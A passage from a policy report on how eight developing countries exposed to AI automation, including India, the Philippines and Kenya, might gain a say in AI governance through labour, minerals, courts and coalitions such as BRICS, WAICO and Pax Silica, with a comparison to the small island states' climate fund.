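The workers had little leverage as suppliers of labour. If they refused to label the videos, they would lose their wages, and the work could move elsewhere, since Sama alone has other offices in Uganda and India. Contracts can also pass through several companies before they reach a worker. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* describes some that run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, which leaves workers unsure whom to bargain with.

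The workers' knowledge was harder to replace. Few people outside Meta could have described that footage, and the workers' account led to inquiries by the British and Kenyan data protection authorities and a class action in the United States. The British regulator and the American court can reach Meta more easily than Kenya can. But the workers could disclose what they knew only once, and they had no say in what the regulators did next.

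Kenyan courts may give workers more lasting leverage over developers. In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Content review there ended three months later, but the case continued. A company that moves its contract to Uganda therefore still faces claims already filed, although leaving may protect it from later ones.

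If Kenyan judges decided that a developer is responsible for its contractors' staff, developers would have to change how they buy data work in Kenya, a small but real part of how they build models. Another Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). The Oversight Lab, Mutemi's organisation, wants stricter rules for the whole outsourcing industry and compensation for data workers (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). For now, Kenya's stronger laws help its workers in court, but they may also lead developers to place their next contract in a country with weaker laws.

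Kenyans might have more bargaining power testing models than labelling images. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards work in Kikuyu needs people who speak it, and nearly all of them are in Kenya. Swahili gives Kenyans less bargaining power because Tanzanians and Ugandans speak it too. Even Kikuyu helps only if the developer cares whether the safeguards work in that language, and it may release the model without testing them. Kenya could press for such tests through its seat in the international testing network, but there is no public sign that it has made its cooperation in the network conditional on anything.

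### Minerals, land and electricity

China has used its control of minerals as leverage. It mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into high-performance magnets, and does nearly 90 percent of the refining, according to *India Joins Pax Silica* in India's World. When the United States raised tariffs, China suspended rare earth exports to the United States and other countries, and Indian car and electronics makers lost supplies too.

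None of the eight has comparable control over any mineral that AI depends on. India refines less than 2 percent of the critical minerals it uses, although the State Department praised its refining capacity when India joined Pax Silica. The Philippines has nickel, copper and cobalt, but other countries mine them too. If it withheld them, its miners would lose income immediately, while buyers looked for other sellers.

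China's success also had a downside, because it pushed the United States to organise other suppliers through Pax Silica. This made Philippine minerals more valuable to Washington. But a country that joins a coalition as a reliable supplier has largely given up the threat to stop supplying. The Philippines can more easily trade its minerals for investment and defence ties, as it has tried to do, than use them to influence AI rules.

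Land and electricity for data centres do better on the second test. A country that refuses a data centre loses few permanent jobs and keeps more power for homes and factories. But a company choosing a site can usually find another country willing to host it. The host's position improves after construction, because the company has spent its money and can't move the building. Economists who study mines and oil fields call this shift the obsolescing bargain.

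The leverage a country gains once data centres are built there may not last long. Operators need new chips every few years, and the American government decides who can buy them, so a host that changed the terms after construction could be left with outdated equipment. But hosting also gives the American side something to lose. Indian officials expect investment in data centres to increase imports from the United States, and a chip supplier has little interest in quarrelling with a large customer.

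When the Philippines reportedly refused to let American law apply at New Clark City, its ownership of the land protected only that site. In a joint statement that Lean reports, two networks of campaigners from developing countries argue that their communities supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water behind AI "without the voice and power" to shape it. They do supply these things, but this gives a country leverage only if it can afford to stop and the buyer can't go elsewhere.

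### How automation lowers the value of cheap labour

For 20 years, these countries mainly had skilled workers at low wages to offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of call-centre work costs an American client $10 in Cebu and $25 in Ohio. Losing access to Cebu would cost the client $15 an hour, so the Philippines has some room to ask for higher wages or better conditions. If an AI system can handle the same calls for $12, losing access to Cebu would cost the client only $2 an hour. If the AI system costs $9, call centres in Cebu have to cut their price to keep the contract.

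The Philippines loses this bargaining power before it loses any jobs. The client can keep every agent in Cebu and still refuse a demand it would have accepted a year earlier, because it now has an alternative. The Philippines has as much to lose as before, and more reason to want a say in AI governance. Employment figures still show growth in Philippine outsourcing, but they would not reveal this loss of bargaining power.

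These countries should therefore bargain early, while clients still need their workers. But the people whose agreement they need are spread across thousands of companies, and a client that outsources its billing calls has no influence over a frontier developer's plans. Experienced staff may stay valuable for longer, since someone has to handle the difficult calls and check the AI system's work. But there are fewer of them, and a strike by 30 people matters less to a client than a strike by 100.

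The hopeful reply is that these countries become more valuable to developers as customers even as AI makes their labour less valuable. Developers need growing sales to pay for chips and data centres, and many of the people who don't yet pay for AI live in countries such as India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. In the first example, if the developer's sales in the country doubled, its loss would rise from $100 million to $200 million. If the country's loss also doubled, from $20 million to $40 million, the payment would rise from $40 million to $80 million.

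That works only if the country keeps a good alternative. If its banks, hospitals and offices came to depend on this one developer's models, so that losing access to them would cost the country $180 million, the payment would drop to $10 million even though the market had doubled. Using several suppliers, or open models that local firms can run, would help prevent this, but it costs money and the open models may be less capable.

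Job losses from automation can also shrink a country's market for AI. A call-centre agent in Manila who loses her job, for example, is less likely to pay for an AI subscription. This is a modest problem for India, which has a large domestic economy, but it could be a serious one for the Philippines, which relies heavily on outsourcing. The argument that exposed countries can bargain with their value as markets is therefore most convincing for India, which already has the most leverage, and does little for Costa Rica, which has about five million people.

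### Strong and weak positions among the eight

The ratings below are a judgement based on the three tests and on what happened when countries tried to use what they have.

| Country | Position | Best thing to bargain with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Strong | A market of 1.4 billion people | Goods exports that the US can tax; few alternatives to American models |
| Philippines | Moderate | Land for the industrial zone, minerals, a military alliance | Relies on the US for defence and most outsourcing contracts |
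| Kenya | Moderate | Courts that accept cases against Meta; speakers of local languages | The government fears losing contracts |
| South Africa | Untested | Minerals, especially platinum | No documented attempt to use them over AI |
| Pakistan | Weak | A large population | Dropped its digital tax within a month |
| Bangladesh | Weak | A large population; an invitation to Pax Silica | Depends on clothing exports |
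| Egypt | Weak | A large population | Needs American licences for advanced chips |
| Costa Rica | Weak | Skilled diplomats | A very small market |

India has much more to bargain with than the others, but even India gave up a tax and did not get the tariff relief it wanted. The Philippines has a piece of land and Kenya has a court's jurisdiction, both of which are hard to move. Kenya's position would be stronger if its government and its workers were on the same side. Pakistan also has a vote on the Security Council, but only until the end of 2026.

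There is no public record of any of these governments demanding a say over frontier models in return for what it offered. They asked for factories, contracts and lower tariffs, which their voters can see. India has the best chance to ask for more, because its trade agreement with the United States is unfinished and American negotiators have brought up AI themselves. It could, for example, ask for early notice of models that can do the work of its IT firms, or for tests in Indian languages before release. Washington would give up much less by agreeing to either than by cutting tariffs, though American developers might well object.

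## Coalitions of exposed countries

An AI developer could easily do without customers in Costa Rica, but the eight countries together have about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population. They would be harder to ignore if they all made the same demand. No well-known group of governments has formed around exposure to automation. The groups these countries belong to are based on other things, such as a shared region or low income, and most of them treat AI's effect on jobs as a minor subject.

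### Where the eight countries already meet

All eight countries belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The table shows their other memberships. WAICO is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

| Country | BRICS, ASEAN or African Union | Pax Silica or WAICO | Strongest position in these groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | BRICS | Pax Silica | Chaired BRICS in 2026 |
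| Philippines | ASEAN | Pax Silica | Chaired ASEAN in 2026 |
| South Africa | BRICS, African Union | WAICO | Can block a BRICS text |
| Egypt | BRICS, African Union | Neither | Can block a BRICS text |
| Kenya | African Union | WAICO | A vote in WAICO, once it ratifies |
| Pakistan | None | WAICO | A vote in WAICO, once it ratifies |
| Bangladesh | None | Invited to Pax Silica; joining WAICO as an observer | No vote |
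| Costa Rica | None | Pax Silica | Signed the Declaration |

BRICS has 11 members, including Brazil, Russia and China, and works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Its labour ministers have probably gone furthest on jobs. Meeting in Brasília in April 2025, they acknowledged that AI could displace workers and widen inequality, and called for social protection and retraining, according to a summary by Molina for the Brazilian presidency. The AI summit that India led in New Delhi ten months later did not go as far.

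But labour ministers rarely control AI policy. BRICS leaders also adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in July 2025 (BRICS, 2025). In September 2026 they met in New Delhi and declared that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They also said they want developing countries to have a more meaningful part in global decisions (El Ciudadano, 2026, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*). They adopted the declaration on 12 September, the same day Dario Amodei called for slower AI development.

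The Philippines had a good opportunity as chair of ASEAN. It led a declaration against fraudulent recruitment, including online job offers that lure people into scam compounds (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*), so a chair can evidently get a text about workers and technology adopted. A declaration on outsourced jobs would have been harder, because Vietnam competes for the same contracts. The Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, instead talked about winning a larger share of the AI race (Magsaysay, 2026, *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race*).

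ASEAN's main text on AI is a voluntary guide from 2024, written mostly for companies. ASEAN's bigger project is a digital trade agreement meant to double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030 (Romero-Alcazar, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework to Double Southeast Asia's Market to $2T*, 2026). Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore took over the chair in November and wants a single ASEAN market. Easier trade would help a Manila firm sell services in Jakarta, but it would help companies that sell AI customer service just as much.

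The African Union's 2024 strategy lists unemployment among AI's risks, but African governments have since concentrated on infrastructure. They proposed a $60 billion AI fund at a 2025 summit in Kigali. Chatham House describes an African "AI factory" scheme that would build models in African languages and charge for them in local currencies. The G77's requests for capacity-building and participation are even more general, which fits a bloc whose members mostly sell little office work abroad.

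### What China's organisation offers

China has made the most concrete offer to developing countries as a group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that it had 38 founding members by 9 November. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to ratify, and the agreement takes effect only after three ratifications, so WAICO still needed two more at that point.

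Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the agreement clause by clause. Decisions are made by a Council of all members, with at least two-thirds present. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. If all 38 countries ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. If only the minimum of 26 members attended, 18 votes would be enough. The rules he describes don't give China a veto.

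Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa would therefore have more formal power in WAICO than India, the Philippines and Costa Rica have in Pax Silica, where nobody votes. They have a reason to ratify soon, because the Council will write its own rules of procedure and could begin work with only three members. Magliveras worries that starting with so few members would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

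The votes may not be about anything important to exposed workers. WAICO's tasks include matching suppliers of AI with buyers, training people, aligning national rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source AI. The matching may mostly mean finding customers for Chinese companies. None of the purposes and functions that Magliveras lists concerns jobs, and none would let members delay a frontier model.

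Xi Jinping has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If WAICO's other 37 members shared all of them equally, each would get about 27 a year. The Philippines alone has promised to retrain more than 300,000 outsourcing workers. The Chinese places could still be valuable if they went to the few officials who test models or negotiate standards.

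### Exchanging one dependence for another

The usual objection to WAICO is that its members would only replace American control of AI with Chinese control. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, notes that most members have limited technology of their own. It leaves open whether they will have a real choice or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

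Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks norms may spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. A tax office might start with a cheap Chinese model, train its staff on it and then buy the testing tools that go with it. After five years, changing suppliers would be expensive, even though no treaty required any of it. She also expects China to gain a dependable group of supporters at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 fears that training officials will make state control of information seem normal.

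Open models reduce this dependence in one respect. A Kenyan hospital that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if the developer objects, whereas a company in San Francisco can close the hospital's account. The hospital would still need later versions, and Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts that Chinese developers earn enough from free models to keep competing. Blablová adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, though WAICO could help if it encouraged better testing.

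American supply has hardly been dependable either. Blablová cites Washington's brief licensing of foreign access to Anthropic's models as a reason China might look like the steadier partner. A small country would probably be sensible to deal with both powers, as some already do. Kenya has joined WAICO and belongs to the testing network that Britain coordinates. Bangladesh plans to begin as a WAICO observer, according to Dhaka's Observer (2026), and has an American invitation to Pax Silica. Its foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said the world was "splintering into two blocs".

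### What middle powers could do together

Chatham House suggests that countries outside the two blocs' rivalry form smaller coalitions. In a compute coalition, members would pool chips, data centres and expertise. Suppose five countries have 400 advanced chips each, and a thorough test of a large model takes 1,500 chips for a week. None could run the test alone, but together they could, with 500 chips left over. Pooling works better for testing than for training because countries can divide a test into separate tasks, while the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly.

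Members of a regulatory coalition would agree on common rules for one problem at a time, such as detecting deepfakes. Chatham House concedes that such groups can't compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, and that they could add more incompatible rules.

Chatham House wants Britain to bring the middle powers together. This might help with safety testing but is less promising for jobs, because Britain buys outsourced work. Exposed countries would need to lead any coalition on jobs themselves.

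Richer groups also invite some of them to meetings. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), France brought India, Kenya and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026, along with Brazil and South Korea. The heads of several AI companies also attended, and the leaders discussed sharing information on incidents. This was unusually good access for three of the eight, but the next host does not have to invite them again.

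### Why sellers of the same work struggle to unite

The Philippine contact-centre association wants to use AI to take business from India. One of its directors told Manila Bulletin that its members want to be "the world's global CX [customer service] partner". Exposed countries can most easily protect their own workers by winning contracts from each other.

In a hypothetical case, an hour of call-centre work costs $10 in both India and the Philippines, and each country has 50 contracts. Both governments are considering a levy of $1 an hour on foreign clients to pay for retraining. If both charge it, neither loses work to the other. If only one does, 20 of its contracts move to the other country, so each government waits for the other to act.

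An agreement between the two would solve this only if Egypt, South Africa, Vietnam and the other sellers also joined. Even then, if an AI system can handle the calls for $10.50 an hour, buyers would switch to it when the countries charged $11. A cartel meant to pay for the effects of automation could therefore speed automation up.

The eight countries also differ in what they need from one another. India has about two-thirds of their combined population and can bargain with Washington on its own. The others would gain a lot from India's support, but India would gain much less from theirs and might have to give up some of its trade aims in return.

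Their ties to rival blocs make it even harder for them to agree on common positions. Three have joined Pax Silica, the American-led group, and three have joined WAICO, the Chinese-led one. All Pax Silica members signed the American statement against strict AI regulation in June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. India, the Philippines and Costa Rica could therefore hardly join Kenya in demanding compulsory limits on frontier models. ASEAN has the same split, with at least seven of its 11 members in WAICO and the Philippines and Singapore in Pax Silica.

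Finally, most of these governments want more AI soon. The BRICS foreign ministers stressed wider access to AI resources when they met in May, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. A minister who has just asked for cheaper models and more chips will find it awkward to ask developers to slow down. A country can consistently ask for good access to today's models and more caution with the next ones, but none of these groups has combined the requests in this way.

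### How small islands won a climate fund

Small island states had even less to bargain with when they formed an alliance in 1990. They produce well under 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so they couldn't threaten to withhold anything. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on the alliance's behalf that rich countries pay into an insurance pool for damage from rising seas, but they refused.

Members of the Alliance of Small Island States made up for their small delegations by taking common positions and getting help from lawyers at a London research group. They also wrote drafts early, submitting the first draft of a protocol to cut emissions in 1994, three years before governments agreed on one in Kyoto. They secured a reserved seat on the bureau that helps run the climate talks, and in 2015 they got the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement. The alliance's 39 members make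 up about a fifth of the countries in the talks, which work by consensus.

Money for "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to, took longer. At the 2021 talks in Glasgow, the G77 asked for a way to pay for it and got only a series of discussions. The next year's talks were in Egypt, and Pakistan chaired the G77. Floods in Pakistan had just killed more than 1,700 people and caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses. The G77 stayed united behind one demand, a new fund. In the last days of the talks, the European Union agreed to the fund on condition that the money went to the most vulnerable countries, and the United States then dropped its opposition.

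Two of the eight countries thus played leading roles in the best-known victory of this kind, and a third, the Philippines, now hosts the fund's board. But contributions are voluntary, and rich countries made sure that the fund implied no legal liability. The United States left the board in March 2025. By late 2025 rich countries had pledged just under $800 million, less than 3 percent of what the 2022 floods cost Pakistan. The fund had not yet paid for any projects by November 2025, three years after the agreement, when it opened its first call for projects, worth $250 million, with the first grants planned for 2026.

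### Which conditions carry over to AI

| What helped the islands | Does it apply to exposed countries? |
|---|---|
| Saving one island took nothing from another | No, they compete for contracts |
| Scientists agreed on the cause of the harm | Partly; exposure is measurable, but the cause of job losses is disputed |
| The whole G77 supported them | Possibly, since all eight belong |
| Yearly talks worked by consensus, with the main polluters present | Partly; the UN dialogue must agree on a text in 2027, but its future is uncertain |
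| They had done little to cause the problem | Partly; they build few frontier models, but they gained from outsourcing |
| They could keep asking for 30 years | No |

The biggest difference between countries exposed to AI automation and small island states threatened by rising seas is that the exposed countries compete with each other. A seawall in Tuvalu doesn't flood the Maldives, but if the Philippines keeps a customer service contract, Egypt may lose one. The moral case for the exposed countries is also less simple, because many people benefit from cheaper customer service, while nobody benefits when an island floods.

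The comparison works better for frontier safety than for jobs. If AI agents disabled banks in Dhaka, no bank in Nairobi would gain, so the countries could ask for warnings and safeguards without competing. They would also find many allies outside the eight, but a coalition that included them would no longer be one of countries exposed to automation.

The existing UN forum, the Global Dialogue, is also a weak substitute for the climate talks. Tanner and colleagues note that it has a mandate to meet only once more. Aneja and Gupta described the United States as absent from the first meeting, while Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser spoke there. On either account, the United States participated far less than it did in the 2022 climate talks, when its agreement mattered.

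Exposed countries can copy the islands' methods without waiting for a perfect forum. Eight labour ministries could share two or three specialists and submit a joint draft to the dialogue. They would need someone to supply a reliable count of lost entry-level jobs, just as climate scientists supplied the case for a fund.

### Demands that both camps could support

A joint demand is most likely to succeed if no country loses contracts by making it and if members of both Pax Silica and WAICO can sign it. Several proposals meet at least one of these conditions.

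| Demand | Documented supporters | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible incident reports and tests in many languages by 2027 | Costa Rica, Chatham House | Does little for jobs |
| A $3 billion Global Fund for AI | UN Secretary-General, South Centre | Pays for skills and computing power, not lost wages |
| Public computing power and a global minimum for decent work | Campaigners from developing countries | No large funder |
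| Data on how people use AI | Developers that made voluntary promises in New Delhi | Developers choose what to publish |
| Early notice of major releases | None of the eight on record | Developers guard their plans |
| Labour-impact assessments before release | None of the eight on record | Hard to forecast clients' decisions |

The Global Fund is the closest thing to adjustment finance that has official support. The South Centre describes it as money for digital skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. At three billion dollars, the fund would be smaller than one month's revenue for the Philippine outsourcing industry, and contributions would be voluntary, as they are for the climate fund. A government that wants the fund to support laid-off workers should ask for that before others settle the rules.

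Campaigners have borrowed more directly from climate diplomacy. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance ask governments to apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but rich ones have more. Lean reports that the two networks also want a worldwide minimum standard for "meaningful and dignified work" and a binding treaty on companies' human rights abuses. These demands address work more seriously than most government texts do. India, the Philippines and Costa Rica would find the treaty hard to reconcile with the American statement they signed in June.

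Information is easier to ask for, because providing it would not raise any seller's prices and so none could undercut the others by staying out. In New Delhi, frontier companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, according to the South Centre. The eight countries could ask them to break down their usage figures by task and by the client's country. If American phone companies had doubled the number of billing calls they handle with AI in a year, the labour ministry in Manila would learn of it before the contracts came up for renewal.

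Early notice of major releases has a precedent in the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the American government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Exposed countries would need only a warning of what a model can do, not access to it. Thirty days is far too short to retrain anyone, and developers would worry about leaks. But clients usually take months to install a new system, and a ministry warned in advance could use that time to identify the contracts at risk.
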